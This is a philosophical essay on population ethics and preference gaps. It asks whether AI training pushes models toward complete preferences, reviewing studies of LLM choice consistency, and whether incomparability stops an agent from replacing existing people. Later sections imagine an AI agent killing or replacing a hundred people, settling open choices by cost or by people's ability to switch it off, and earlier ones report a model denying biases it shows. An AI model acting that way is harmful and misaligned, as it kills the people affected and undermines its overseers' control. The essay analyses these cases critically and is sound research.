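Their argument for Stochastic Dominance raises a similar problem. An agent is coin-flip indifferent between X and Y if she doesn't care which goes with heads and which with tails. Francis and Gustafsson prove that this relation is transitive, using the transitivity of preference and the Sure-Thing Principle, under which we ignore any states in which two gambles have the same outcome. Someone with a gap between an apple and an orange is surely coin-flip indifferent between an apple and poison, and between poison and an orange. She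 must therefore be coin-flip indifferent between the apple and the orange. The result required by Stochastic Dominance then follows as it did for the contract.

For Alice's worlds, a version of World 1 (no Alice) in which Bob loses 50 units could serve as the poison. World 1 and World 2 are both better than that version at every level in the band, so the argument works if each critical level counts as a dimension that the agent cares about. On Bader's ranking, nothing is comparable with both World 1 and World 2, so the argument doesn't apply. Bader accepts Stochastic Dominance for other reasons, but it doesn't commit him to Personal Good. Stochastic Dominance doesn't rank P and Q when applied to whole outcomes, because their outcomes are incomparable. Personal Good ranks them by applying the same test to each person's welfare.

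### What a person-affecting theorist can give up

Someone who refuses to compare outcomes with different people already rejects same-number anonymity, so neither theorem applies to them. Someone else might follow Lederman and reject Independence. Neither move is enough, because the conflict over P and Q arises without these axioms. Tarsney and colleagues prove more generally that Personal Good and Negative Dominance rule out gaps that survive small improvements between a population and the same population with one more person.

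Both moves also have drawbacks. Without anonymity, we lose the natural way to conclude that it is better for Beth to exist at 12 than for Ann to exist at 10. Without Independence, we can no longer use the critical levels to rank gambles by expected value. Thornley's POST agents have this second drawback because they violate Independence. Such an agent has no preference between earning $3 over a short trajectory and $5 over a long one. But suppose it gets each option with only probability one half, and otherwise gets a coin toss between a short and a long trajectory that both earn nothing. Both mixtures now include both lengths, so Neutrality+ applies, and if a dollar counts equally at each length, the agent prefers the mixture with $5.

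Tarsney and colleagues report that Bader, who discovered their puzzle independently, would give up Personal Good. He would then deny that the improved P is better than Q, although Alice and Beth are just as likely to exist under P and would have better lives if they did. This is awkward for someone who thinks that what is better overall consists entirely of what is better for people. Bader could reply that a chance of a good life isn't a benefit, because nobody gains from how their life might have gone. What is good for people would then depend only on how things turn out.

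Egalitarians have another reason to reject Personal Good. Suppose a coin toss gives two people either welfare 1 each or nothing each. Personal Good implies that a toss that gives one of them slightly more than 1 and the other nothing is better, but an egalitarian may prefer the first toss because it guarantees equality. This reason doesn't apply to P and Q, however. If Bob lives at 12 in every outcome, everyone who exists in the improved P has the same welfare, whereas in Q Bob is better off than Alice or Beth.

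Tarsney and colleagues also describe a gamble with infinitely many possible outcomes. Each person, if they exist, has a two-thirds chance of welfare 1 and a one-third chance of −1, but the number of people varies across outcomes so that total welfare is certain to be −1. Reversing all the signs gives everyone worse chances but guarantees a total of +1. Personal Good favours the first gamble, even though its total is certain to be negative. If total welfare determines which outcomes are better, Personal Good therefore conflicts with Negative Dominance even when the ranking has no gaps. At least one of the principles must fail in infinite cases, which should make us less confident in that principle elsewhere, though P and Q are finite cases with only three people and one coin.

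Rejecting Personal Good might not be enough either. *Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance* (2023) relies on a weaker principle, that a prospect is better if it is better for somebody who is sure to exist and worse for nobody. If Bob gains one unit in both outcomes of the original P, then P is better for Bob, who is sure to exist, and leaves the prospects of Alice and Beth unchanged. On a natural reading, the principle then implies that P is better than Q. But with a band from 0 to 20, the outcomes of P are still incomparable with those of Q, so Negative Dominance still implies that P is not better.

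A person-affecting theorist can hardly deny that the same person can exist in different possible outcomes. Denying it would make all these principles empty, but it would also remove the reason for ranking World 3 above World 2.

That leaves Negative Dominance, which Tarsney and colleagues consider the most natural principle for believers in gaps to reject. They suggest a weaker replacement. For one gamble to be better than another, on every acceptable completion of the ranking some outcome of the first must beat some outcome of the second, but the pair of outcomes can differ between completions. The improved P passes this test because creating both Alice and Beth is better than creating one of them at critical levels below 14, and creating neither is better than creating one at levels above 10. Tarsney and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that the weaker principle is compatible with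 their other assumptions in finite cases.

The drawback is that an agent may prefer the improved P while knowing that, however the coin lands, it won't prefer the result to anything Q could have produced. This is easier to accept if gaps in the agent's preferences reflect conflicts among complete rankings. *Separable social welfare evaluation without completeness* (Miyagishima and Yoshida 2026) develops incomplete criteria for cases such as climate policy and pandemics, where people disagree about how much inequality matters. They can all favour the same gamble for different reasons. This explanation suits a critical-band view but not Bader's, on which there is nothing for the rankings to conflict about.

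Finally, one could reject the whole method. It seems odd that principles about gambles should settle whether an artist's life is comparable with a banker's, or three people with two. If the goodness of outcomes is more basic than the goodness of gambles, and some outcomes are incomparable, then one of the principles about gambles must be false, even if we can't tell which. How convincing this is depends on the independent case for gaps. Someone who agrees with Bader that a life and its absence cannot be compared has such a case, but someone who adopted gaps only to escape Shah's money pump does not. A single critical level would also avoid the money pump, although it would give up the neutrality that made gaps attractive.

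## Whether training pushes agents toward completeness

People might expect advanced AI to have complete preferences because they think that gaps in preferences are irrational, that a capable agent would choose to remove its own gaps, or that training would remove them. These claims are largely independent. Training rewards performance on particular tasks, so it might not remove gaps even if Gustafsson is right that they are irrational. It might also fill rational gaps as a side effect of teaching something else. The agent's own choice matters only if it has some control over its training or its successor's.

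### Selection against exploitable agents

The usual argument that training would produce complete preferences is based on the risk of exploitation. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, sets it out as follows. An agent that violates the axioms of expected utility theory will accept some series of trades that guarantees it a loss. Developers will work hard to make AI systems competent, competition will weed out less competent systems, and AI systems will help improve their successors. If being exploitable makes a system less competent, these pressures should push systems towards satisfying the axioms, including completeness.

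Bales rejects this argument, partly because nobody has found a money pump that works on every agent that violates the continuity axiom. He suspects that the exploitability argument succeeds for completeness, since he wants only to predict behaviour, but he doesn't develop the point. Petersen's results count against that suspicion, because an agent that follows DSM can keep its gaps and avoid every sure loss.

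Selection may also be weaker than the argument assumes. Company boards survive in competitive markets although they decide by majority vote, which can produce cycles even if every member has consistent preferences. Bales points out that exploitable preferences harm an agent only if somebody knows about them and is willing and able to take advantage, or if events present the wrong series of choices. A system that satisfies every axiom can still fall for false information, so developers might do better to improve, for example, its knowledge of the stock market. He concludes that training will push systems towards behaving like unexploitable agents, mainly in situations they are likely to meet.

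Training an agent to avoid wasteful choices seems to put little pressure on it to fill gaps in its preferences between populations. A system that learns to write code may stop making choices that waste its time or money without deciding whether a particular person should exist. A chess program can play far better than any human without ranking anything outside the game. Developers also have reasons to limit what an agent has preferences about, since an agent with preferences about everything can do more damage when it is wrong. But if developers later ask such a system to plan for future generations, its choices will depend on how its training generalises.

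Early writers such as Stephen Omohundro expected AI systems to rewrite themselves to remove exploitable preferences, but Bales doubts that they would. He also notes that an agent with cyclic preferences has a reason not to build a consistent successor, because the successor would pay for things the agent considers worse. An agent whose preferences have gaps because it uses a critical band has no such reason to resist being given a single critical level from within the band, so even weak pressure from training could make its preferences complete.

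### What a reward does to a gap

Training can also fill gaps when nobody exploits the agent. In reinforcement learning, each attempt at a task receives a numerical reward, and any two rewards can be compared. DSM keeps an agent from losing anything by its own ranking, but the reward may rank outcomes that the agent does not. If World 3 (Alice at 12) receives even slightly more reward than World 1 (no Alice), an agent that picks between them at random gets less reward than it could, and training will teach it to choose World 3.

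The designers needn't intend this. Many language models learn from human comparisons of possible answers. A reward model assigns each answer a score s and treats the probability that people choose answer i over answer j as

1 / (1 + e^(sⱼ − sᵢ)).

This is the Bradley–Terry model, which Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, describe as the basis of such reward models. Suppose it learns from comparisons of Alice's worlds made by a group of people, half with a critical level of 5 and half with 15. They all prefer World 3 to World 2 (Alice at 10), but they split evenly between World 1 and each of the other two. No scores can fit these answers, because the even splits require all three worlds to have the same score, while the unanimous preference requires World 3 to score higher than World 2.

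If each comparison comes up equally often, the best-fitting scores put World 1 halfway between the other two. The model then predicts that about 68% of people will choose World 3 over World 1, and about 68% will choose World 1 over World 2. An agent that maximizes this score will create Alice at 12 but not at 10. It has acquired a critical level between 10 and 12, though nobody who supplied the comparisons holds such a level.

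A different reward can have the opposite effect. The DReST reward does not rank trajectory lengths in a fixed order, and agents trained with it learned to vary their choices. Gradient descent therefore has no general tendency to make preferences complete. It moves an agent towards whatever earns more reward, and ordinary rewards score outcomes on a single scale.

Complete preferences might still be simpler. A critical level is one number, whereas a band needs two, and an agent with a band also needs DSM and a memory of the plans it has turned down. For any agent that follows DSM, one can construct a similarly capable agent with a complete ranking, and that agent will often be easier to describe. If training favours simple solutions, it may produce the agent with complete preferences first.

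This argument seems weaker than the one about rewards. Training may not find a simpler agent even if one exists, particularly if the reward favours gaps. Preferences that are easy to write as a formula may also be hard for a neural network to learn, and some gaps, such as Bader's, are simple to describe. Bales mentions, as a consideration against the argument, that more intelligent agents can represent the world in more detail and so have more complicated preferences, which are harder to make consistent.

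### What "Utility Engineering" measured

The best-known evidence that models' preferences become more complete as the models become more capable comes from *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025). The researchers wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, ranging from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth, and asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of them. The models had to answer "A" or "B". For most experiments, the researchers asked each question ten times and averaged the answers over both orders of the options.

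They then fitted a Thurstonian model, in which the utility of each outcome x varies from one answer to the next around a mean μ(x), with variance σ²(x). The probability of choosing x over y is

Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The fitted utilities predicted the choices of larger models more accurately. Larger models also had fewer cycles in their preferences, with a cycle in under 1% of sampled triples for the largest.

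Mazeika and colleagues used average confidence as a proxy for completeness, measuring how consistently a model picks the same outcome when the question is repeated and reworded. More capable models were more confident. The researchers caution that greater confidence alone doesn't show whether the preferences are coherent or arranged at random.

On the behavioural definition that Thornley uses, a model that always picks the same outcome from a pair has a preference, so high confidence is some evidence against gaps. But an average over 500 very different outcomes is weak evidence about any particular kind of comparison. A model could be certain that a kayak is better than an asteroid, and about thousands of similar pairs, and still have a gap whenever two outcomes differ in the number of people.

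The researchers also estimated how models trade off lives. For each group of people, they fitted the curve U(N) = a ln N + b to the utility of N lives, then calculated how many lives in one group had the same utility as one life in another. By this estimate, GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and about ten Christian lives for the life of one atheist. When asked directly, the same model may deny valuing some nationalities above others.

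These results don't bear directly on the person-affecting restriction, because saving one group instead of another doesn't by itself change who ever lives. The method also can't detect a gap, because the fitted curves would give a single exchange rate even if a model had no preference between one Japanese life and any number of American lives from five to twenty.

### Gaps, indifference and noise

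Some models always answer "A" to certain questions, whichever option comes first. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way of expressing indifference when the question doesn't allow it. In their example, GPT-4o always answers "A" when it has to choose between $3,000 and a car, but it reliably chooses $10,000 over the car and the car over $1,000. They also find that the fitted utilities predict other choices better when such answers are counted as an even split.

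However, a gap could produce the same answers. Even if $3,000 and the car were incomparable, $10,000 could be enough of an improvement to make the money better than the car. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) uses the small-improvement test to separate the two cases, and points out that standard revealed preference theory can't do so because it assumes completeness. If GPT-4o were indifferent between $3,000 and the car, it should choose $3,100 over the car. If it still answered "A" in both orders, that would suggest a gap, or that it hadn't taken the extra $100 into account.

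A single forced choice cannot show whether a language model's preferences are complete. According to *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), when a model must answer with a single token, its token selection is mathematically the same as a standard model of choice with random utilities. Any probability of answering "A" therefore fits some pair of utilities. A gap in the model's preferences could show up only in how its answers to different questions fit together.

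Even then, a flexible enough utility model can hide the gap. Suppose a language model picks World 3 over World 2 95% of the time, but picks between World 1 and either of them almost at random. We can give Worlds 2 and 3 mean utilities of 10 and 12, each with a standard deviation of 0.86, and World 1 a mean of 10 with a standard deviation of 20. Mazeika and colleagues' formula then predicts that the language model will choose World 3 over World 2 95% of the time, and over World 1 only 54% of the time. This fits the choices well, but represents the gap as a very uncertain utility for World 1.

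Chawla and colleagues use a stricter test, which assumes that random noise affects every option in the same way. Any single ranking with such noise satisfies strong stochastic transitivity:

if P(i over j) ≥ ½ and P(j over k) ≥ ½, then P(i over k) ≥ max(P(i over j), P(j over k)).

In the example, the model picks World 3 over World 2 in 95% of trials and World 2 over World 1 in half of them, so it should pick World 3 over World 1 at least 95% of the time. If the model has a preferential gap instead, that figure should be near 50%. The small-improvement test therefore also works for noisy agents, provided they reliably recognise the improvement when they see it by itself.

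Chawla and colleagues asked seven open-weight models to compare 50 jokes, the populations of 50 cities, the half-lives of 50 isotopes, and 50 people whom a runaway car might kill. In nearly every case, the models' choices were more inconsistent than one noisy ranking could explain. The inconsistencies remained when the researchers held the wording and order of the options fixed. One model, GPT-OSS 20B, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

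This doesn't contradict the low rate of cycles that Mazeika and colleagues found. A model can violate strong stochastic transitivity without having cyclic preferences, and the two studies used different models and different kinds of outcome.

Chawla and colleagues suggest that the models contain several consistent rankings and draw one at random for each answer. On the runaway car questions, the effective number of rankings ranged from 1 for Gemma 4 31B to nearly 5 for DeepSeek-R1 14B, and was about 2.6 for human respondents. Some of these rankings may be different ways of making mistakes rather than conflicting moral views. The same method found about three rankings in Qwen 2.5 14B's answers about which of two cities has more people, a question that has a correct answer.

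A mixture of rankings also behaves differently from the subagents that represent an incomplete ranking, because it applies one ranking at a time, while the subagents prefer one option to another only if they all agree. Suppose a model draws a critical level of 5 or 15 with equal chance before each choice. In the two-step money pump, it gives up World 3 for World 1 if it first draws 15, and then takes World 2 if it next draws 5, so Alice ends up with the worse life a quarter of the time. Training on sequences of choices could teach the model to avoid this, either by settling on one level or by remembering what it had turned down.

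### Whether models act on the rankings

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the measurement with seven newer models. They asked about policies and about saving the lives of people of different religions, people of different nationalities, and animals of different species. On average, a single set of utilities for each model and subject predicted 94.4% of the choices held back for testing.

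Then they tested whether the models would work harder for outcomes they ranked highly. Each model wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a fictional competition in which a sponsor would fund some outcome if the entry won. Judges who didn't know about the outcomes preferred the entry with the higher-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance. Urging the model to do its best produced the better entry 76.8% of the time, so the models had room to improve.

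This makes it harder to infer an agent's goals from its forced choices. A model's answers about populations might form a complete ranking that has no effect on the housing policy it drafts. But the experiment measured only writing quality, and a model that doesn't work harder for a preferred outcome might still choose that outcome when it can bring it about.

### A test with different people

Nobody appears to have published the experiment needed here, a small-improvement test on outcomes in which different people exist. *The Greatest Good Benchmark* (2025) is fairly close in subject. It measures whether models endorse harming some people to help others and whether they care equally about everyone, but neither question is about creating people.

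A first test could use Alice's worlds. The questions would have to make clear that nobody has yet conceived Alice, since a model might otherwise take World 1 to involve her death, and that everyone else is equally well off in each world. Suppose the model picks World 3 over World 2 95% of the time and World 2 over World 1 half the time. Its choices between World 3 and World 1 would then distinguish a single ranking from the alternatives.

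| How the model chooses | World 3 over World 2 | World 2 over World 1 | World 3 over World 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One critical level of 10, with equal noise for every world | 95% | 50% | 95% |
| A gap, with a random pick | 95% | 50% | 50% |
| A critical level of 5 or 15, drawn once per conversation | 95% | 50% | 50% |

To tell the last two apart, one could ask about Alice and Beth in the same conversation. A model that had drawn a critical level would create both women or neither, whereas independent random picks would agree only half the time. (A model might also repeat its first answer just to seem consistent, so the experimenters would need control questions.)

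Adding an answer such as "neither is better" may give misleading results, though it seems an easier way to find gaps. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, gave four models somebody else's preferences and asked questions that those preferences didn't always settle. When neither of two bundles was better item by item, all four models almost always favoured the one with the best single item, even against a bundle of twenty items, and they rarely mentioned that this was an assumption. Offering "not enough information" as an answer helped Gemini 2.5 Pro recognise incomparable pairs, but it led Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose that answer even when the stated preferences settled the question. These tests covered reasoning about other people's preferences, so they don't show that the models' own preferences are complete. But they suggest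 that a designer can't create gaps just by describing a critical band in a model's instructions, because the model may fill them without saying so.

To find out whether training makes preferences more complete, experimenters would have to give one model the same test at several stages of training. They could train one copy on ordinary human comparisons and another with a reward that favours varied choices between populations of different sizes. If the first copy went from choosing World 3 over World 1 50% of the time to 95%, while its choices between World 3 and World 2 stayed the same, training would have given it a preference between World 3 and World 1 that it previously lacked.

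## Whether incomparability protects existing people from replacement

An agent can keep the gaps in its preferences, avoid every sure loss and still do terrible things to existing people. Replacement means ending the lives of existing people and creating others in their place. Under the person-affecting restriction, ending those lives is bad and creating the new ones is neutral.

Suppose a hundred people will each have lifetime welfare of 50 if an agent leaves them alone. If it kills them early, they will have 20. Death doesn't remove them from history, so they still count, and killing them is worse by 3,000 units at every critical level. Now suppose the agent can use the space and resources they leave behind to create 1,000 people at 60. At critical level c, the difference between replacing the hundred and leaving them alone is

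(2,000 + 60,000 − 1,100c) − (5,000 − 100c) = 57,000 − 1,000c.

| Critical levels that count | Range of the difference | Replacing the hundred is |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 40 | +57,000 to +17,000 | better, so required |
| 0 to 70 | +57,000 to −13,000 | incomparable, so permitted |
| Every real number | unlimited in both directions | incomparable, so permitted |

None of these rankings forbids the killing if the agent also creates enough new people, and how many is enough depends on the band. With levels from 0 to 40, killing the hundred is worse than leaving them alone if the agent creates 50 people or fewer, incomparable if the agent creates 51 to 149, and better if the agent creates 150 or more. With levels from 0 to 70, the two options are incomparable for any number above 50.

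The 1,000 newcomers can also offset much more than an early death. With a band from 0 to 70, they offset any total loss to the hundred of less than 60,000 units. The agent could therefore torture the hundred until their lives averaged just above −550, and the result would still not be worse.

If every level counts, the ranking is the same as Bader's, and a single newcomer is enough to make the replacement permissible, even if the newcomer's life is miserable. This is uncomfortable for Bader, who objects that impersonal utilitarianism treats people as replaceable. Greaves describes a fuller version of Bader's view, with a second relation that sometimes ranks populations of different sizes. But that relation never ranks the smallest available population against a larger one, so the fuller version doesn't forbid this replacement either.

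When both futures contain the same number of people, Bader's ranking even favours replacement. Suppose the hundred would have had 1,000 descendants at 50, and the newcomers at 60 would exist instead of those descendants. Both futures then contain 1,100 people, and replacement has the higher total, 62,000 against 55,000, so it ranks higher at every critical level.

### How a neutral addition cancels a loss

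Broome's argument for greedy neutrality explains why this happens, and it doesn't rely on a band. In his own example, one man loses twenty years of life and one woman comes into existence, but the argument also applies to the hundred.

1. Adding 1,000 people at 50 and leaving the hundred at 50 is neutral, so the result is not worse than leaving the hundred alone.
2. From there, lowering the hundred to 20 and raising the others to 60 is an improvement, because the same people exist and total welfare rises by 7,000.
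3. If leaving the hundred alone were better than this last outcome, then by transitivity it would also be better than the outcome in step 1, which contradicts step 1.

So replacing the hundred is not worse than leaving them alone. One could reject step 2 by denying that the gains of the many can outweigh the losses of the few, but that changes how the ranking compares outcomes for a fixed group of people.

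Broome thinks that a bad thing and a neutral thing should add up to a bad thing. His main practical worry is climate change, which he expects to kill tens of millions of people. It will also change who lives, because people who die early have fewer children and mass migration affects births. These population changes persist for generations, so they will probably be large. If they are neutral in the greedy way, Broome says, we have to expect the killing and the population changes together to be neutral rather than bad. He finds this absurd and gives up neutrality about goodness.

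In *Weighing Lives* (2004), which develops the argument, Broome considers greediness the most serious objection to incommensurable populations. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Broome and the Intuition of Neutrality*, replies that the objection relies on two meanings of "neutral". A change is neutral if, by itself, it makes the world neither better nor worse. It is strongly neutral if it also never alters how the resulting world compares with others. Strong neutrality can't be greedy, but neither Rabinowicz nor Broome accepts it. There is no reason to expect a good or bad change to stay good or bad when combined with one that is neutral in the ordinary sense.

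Rabinowicz acknowledges that two outcomes can be incommensurable even when existing people would lose a great deal. In one of his examples, Adam and Eve have welfare levels of 30 and 40 in the first outcome. In the second, they are both at 3, as are a hundred additional people. The outcomes are incommensurable if 1 and 3 are both within the neutral range, because the ranking depends on the critical level. The larger population scores higher at a critical level of 1 (204 to 68) but lower at a level of 3 (0 to 64). He grants that the supporting argument is less compelling here, because Adam and Eve each lose far more than any of the others gain.

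He also uses the climate example against Broome, who thinks the critical level is vague. On that view, it would often be indeterminate whether such an event is bad, and Rabinowicz doesn't see why this is more credible than incommensurability. Greaves makes a related point by distinguishing "this was not intuitively supposed to be part of neutrality" from "this is implausible". Thornley, by contrast, lists implausibly greedy neutrality among the objections in *Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates*.

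Rabinowicz seems right that greediness doesn't make neutrality inconsistent, but his reply doesn't protect the hundred from replacement. On his account of parity, someone who prefers replacing them makes no mistake, and he leaves open how to choose between such outcomes. His reply therefore won't satisfy anyone who was drawn to neutrality because it seemed to let us judge a killing without considering who might be born afterwards.

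### Killing without successors

An agent may not need to create anybody. Broome notes that failing to bring people into existence is neutral if adding them is, and that it is equally greedy. Suppose again that the hundred would have 1,000 descendants at 50, but this time the agent kills them early and nobody takes the descendants' place. The difference from leaving them alone is

(2,000 − 100c) − (55,000 − 1,100c) = −53,000 + 1,000c.

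On the band from 0 to 40, this value is always negative, so the killing is worse than leaving the hundred and their descendants alone. On the band from 0 to 70, it ranges from −53,000 to +17,000, so the two options are incomparable. Widening the band therefore removes the requirement to replace people, but also makes extinction permissible.

Complete rankings can also fail to protect existing people from replacement. A common objection to negative utilitarianism, the view that we should only minimise suffering, is that it would require killing everyone. In *The world destruction argument*, Knutsson (2019) argues that traditional utilitarianism is at least as vulnerable. In his "Suboptimal Earth", someone can kill all sentient beings on Earth and replace them with genetically modified beings, brains in vats or sentient machines whose total welfare would be slightly greater. "Suboptimal Paradise"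 is similar, except that the beings killed already live without suffering. Traditional utilitarianism requires the killing in both cases. Dale Jamieson described this replacement argument in 1984, but Knutsson says philosophers barely mentioned it afterwards.

A higher critical level doesn't solve the problem. Any single level below 57 requires the agent to replace the hundred with 1,000 people at 60, and any level above 53 requires it to kill the hundred if they would otherwise have 1,000 descendants at 50. An agent with a single critical level therefore has to kill in at least one of the two situations, and in both if the level is between 53 and 57. An agent with a band from 0 to 70 may refuse in both. This is an advantage of gaps, but it protects the hundred only if something else makes the agent refuse.

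### What an agent does with a permission

Petersen's rule, DSM, excludes only plans that are worse than another available plan. An agent with a band from 0 to 70 can leave the hundred alone, kill them, or kill them and create the 1,000. Killing them and stopping there is worse than leaving them alone, so DSM excludes that plan and permits the other two. If the agent has already killed the hundred, DSM requires it to create the 1,000, because the agent remembers that it could have left the hundred alone, which was better than killing them and stopping. This memory also protects the agent from money pumps, but it gives the agent no reason not to start a replacement.

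An agent that picks at random between the two acceptable plans kills the hundred half the time. If it tossed a coin for each of ten such communities, its chance of sparing them all would be less than one in a thousand.

A designer might have the agent settle choices that its ranking leaves open by a secondary aim, such as cost. If replacement is a cent cheaper, that cent then decides whether a hundred people die early. The agent doesn't value the cent more than their lives, since its ranking would never let a cent outweigh even a small loss to them in a fixed population. But once the newcomers have cancelled that loss, only the cent is left to decide the choice. The existing people may also use energy or land that the agent wants for its other tasks, or they may be able to switch it off. An agent that settled open choices by these aims would tend to choose replacement.

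Using cost to choose between incomparable options can also bring back a cycle. Suppose leaving the hundred at 50 costs 3, replacing them costs 2, and a plan on which they live at 49 costs 1. To save money, the agent moves from leaving them at 50 to replacing them, and then to the plan at 49. But it prefers the hundred to live at 50 rather than 49, so it returns to the first plan. DSM avoids this if the agent excludes the plan at 49 before considering cost, in which case it chooses replacement.

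Utilitarians often reply to examples like these that killing is unlikely to be the best option in real life. An agent with gaps can give a similar reply. If it could create the 1,000 and also spare the hundred, that plan would be 3,000 units better than replacement at every level, and DSM would exclude replacement. But sparing the hundred may leave room for fewer newcomers. If it means creating up to 50 fewer, sparing the hundred is still better. If it means creating more than 50 fewer, replacement becomes acceptable again on the band from 0 to 70. The protection is therefore strongest when resources are plentiful, and an agent that always finds a use for more resources will rarely be in that position.

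An agent modelled on POST behaves differently because it ignores the probabilities of different population sizes. Suppose another system has a 90% chance of replacing the hundred. The agent could lower this to 10%, but the hundred would then lose one unit in total whatever happened. The agent would let the other system go ahead, but it would not accept such a loss to make replacement more likely either.

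Such an agent will often refuse to kill the hundred itself. If the newcomers might fail to appear after the killing, and might appear without it, then killing the hundred leaves them worse off at each population size. But suppose 1,000 newcomers could exist only if somebody killed the hundred, and the agent could wait until the newcomers' creation was certain before killing anyone. Then the agent's choice would change only the probability of each population size, not how well people fare at that size. The agent would not sacrifice anything to replace the hundred or to save them, and it might replace them if doing so required no sacrifice.

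### The veto rule as a protection

A simple repair is to make the agent keep its current plan unless it strictly prefers another. If the current plan is to leave the hundred alone and the band runs from 0 to 70, this veto rule blocks replacement, because replacement is worse at critical levels above 57. The rule doesn't block replacement on the band from 0 to 40, because replacement is better at every level in that band.

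The rule also blocks many actions we would want an agent to take. Suppose a reform would give each of the hundred 5 more units of welfare and also lead to 20 more births at 40. The difference ranges from +1,300 to −100, so the agent keeps the old policy. If the reform led to 20 fewer births instead, the difference would range from −300 to +1,100, and the agent would still keep the old policy. Taxes, schools and social security all have lasting effects on how many people are born, so an agent with a wide enough band would veto most large reforms. On Bader's ranking, a difference of one birth would be enough for a veto.

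The rule's protection also depends on which plan is current. If another system has already arranged to replace the hundred, the veto rule forbids the agent to cancel the arrangement, because leaving them alone is not strictly better than replacing them. A reader of *Repugnance and replacement*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that switching from one world to another could be bad in both directions. To remove any bias towards the default, the reply suggested imagining an obviously terrible one, in which the existing people face endless torture.

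This suggestion creates a problem for the veto rule. If the hundred people would otherwise live at −100, replacing them is better than the default by at least 2,000 units at every level from 0 to 70. Raising them to 50 is also better than the default. The veto rule allows the agent to switch to either plan, but an agent offered replacement first won't later switch to the plan that raises them to 50.

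Wentworth and Lorell's contract between subagents was an argument against this kind of veto rule. Suppose the current plan is equally likely to leave the hundred alone or to replace them with 1,000 people at 59. If the plan is to leave them alone, the agent can switch only to replacing them with 1,000 people at 60. If the plan is to replace them, it can switch only to leaving them alone. The veto rule blocks both switches. If the agent made both, the hundred would be just as likely to die, but any newcomers would live at 60 instead of 59, an expected gain of 500 units at every critical level. An agent that looks ahead therefore has a reason to abandon its vetoes, including the one that would have saved the hundred. DSM also rules out keeping both vetoes. But it permits the agent to leave the hundred alone whichever plan it starts with, so it still allows a policy of protecting existing people,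 though not one of always protecting the current plan.

### Forbidding the killing itself

An agent could get that policy by first discarding every plan in which it kills people without their consent and then applying DSM to the rest. Unlike a wider band, this constraint on the agent's own conduct works even when every critical level favours replacement. It doesn't depend on the default, and it allows the reforms that the veto rule blocked, as long as they don't involve killing.

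A welfare ranking without gaps would also need the constraint, so the obvious complaint that the constraint provides all the protection isn't specific to rankings with gaps. Knutsson mentions the familiar case of a doctor who can kill one patient and use her organs to save five others. If the six have equally good lives to look forward to, killing her is better at every critical level, because the same people exist either way. Anyone who thinks the doctor must not kill her already accepts a constraint on what one may do to people, even to bring about a better outcome. Replacement gives no new reason for such a constraint, though it makes the stakes larger.

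Adding some other non-consequentialist value may not be enough. Knutsson describes a theory that values beauty and treats courage as a virtue whatever its consequences. One could still accuse this theory of requiring an agent to eliminate the world and create a happier and more beautiful one, provided the agent did so courageously. The constraint has to be about killing. Knutsson thinks killing to prevent worse things is among the least objectionable kinds of killing, whereas creating new beings with more positive welfare does not seem enough to justify killing. This suggests a constraint with an exception for preventing greater harm but none for adding happy people.

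The constraint would also need to specify which risks it forbids, since almost any large policy raises somebody's chance of dying early. The agent could hardly act if every such increase were forbidden, but if only deliberate killing were forbidden, it could take over farmland and let people starve. A workable version would have to forbid foreseeable deprivation but allow ordinary risks, and drawing that line is a problem for law and moral philosophy generally.

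Voluntary replacement would remain possible. Knutsson quotes the philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö, who has written hopefully about humanity stepping down in favour of wiser and happier beings, and who imagines a sky in which every light is a "blissful robot". As far as Knutsson knows, Tännsjö doesn't propose killing anyone. If the existing hundred live out their lives at 50 and choose not to have children, they lose nothing when others succeed them. Someone who accepts the person-affecting restriction can be neutral about such a succession.

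Consent is harder to judge when people accept a theory that recommends their own death. In an online exchange about his paper, Knutsson considered a version of the thought experiment in which almost all humans have adopted utilitarianism and colonised the universe before someone invents a way to replace them. Their beliefs might make replacement less of an imposition, but they could accept utilitarianism without consenting to be killed.

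### Counting the losses of existing people

One could instead protect the hundred by changing whose welfare counts. Broome suggests that neutrality might survive as a claim about responsibility rather than goodness. We may be entitled to ignore the good or bad effects of a change in population, as a couple may decline to have a child even if having one would make the world better. If an agent ignores the newcomers, it counts only the hundred's loss of 3,000 from the replacement. But an agent that is merely entitled to ignore the newcomers can still count them, so the hundred are protected only if it is obliged to ignore them.

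Presentism and necessitarianism impose that obligation. *Repugnance and replacement* tests them and several other views on a larger case with three possible futures.

| | 8 billion current humans | 1 trillion future humans | Artificial minds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human future | 1,000 each | 1,000 each | none |
| Servant future | 2,000 each | 2,000 each | 10 trillion at 1 each |
| Replacement future | killed early, at 10 each | never born | 11 trillion at 10,000 each |

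Under presentism and necessitarianism, the servant future is the best choice, because it is best for the people alive now, who are also the only people who will exist whatever happens. This protects them, but leaves 10 trillion minds with lives barely worth living when they could have had excellent ones. The protection may also be temporary. Once 1,000 newcomers exist alongside the hundred, a presentist counts everybody, and sacrificing the hundred to raise the newcomers from 50 to 60 becomes an improvement.

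Views that count harms or complaints do surprisingly badly. If the agent can choose only between the human future and the replacement future, Christopher Meacham's version of harm minimization recommends the human future, because only the 8 billion can fall short of what they could have had, and only if the agent kills them. But adding the servant future makes the view recommend killing them, even though the agent won't choose the servant future. In the human future, 1.008 trillion people now fall short by 1,000 units each, for a total of 1,008 trillion, whereas in the replacement future the 8 billion fall short by 1,990 each, for a total of about 16 trillion.

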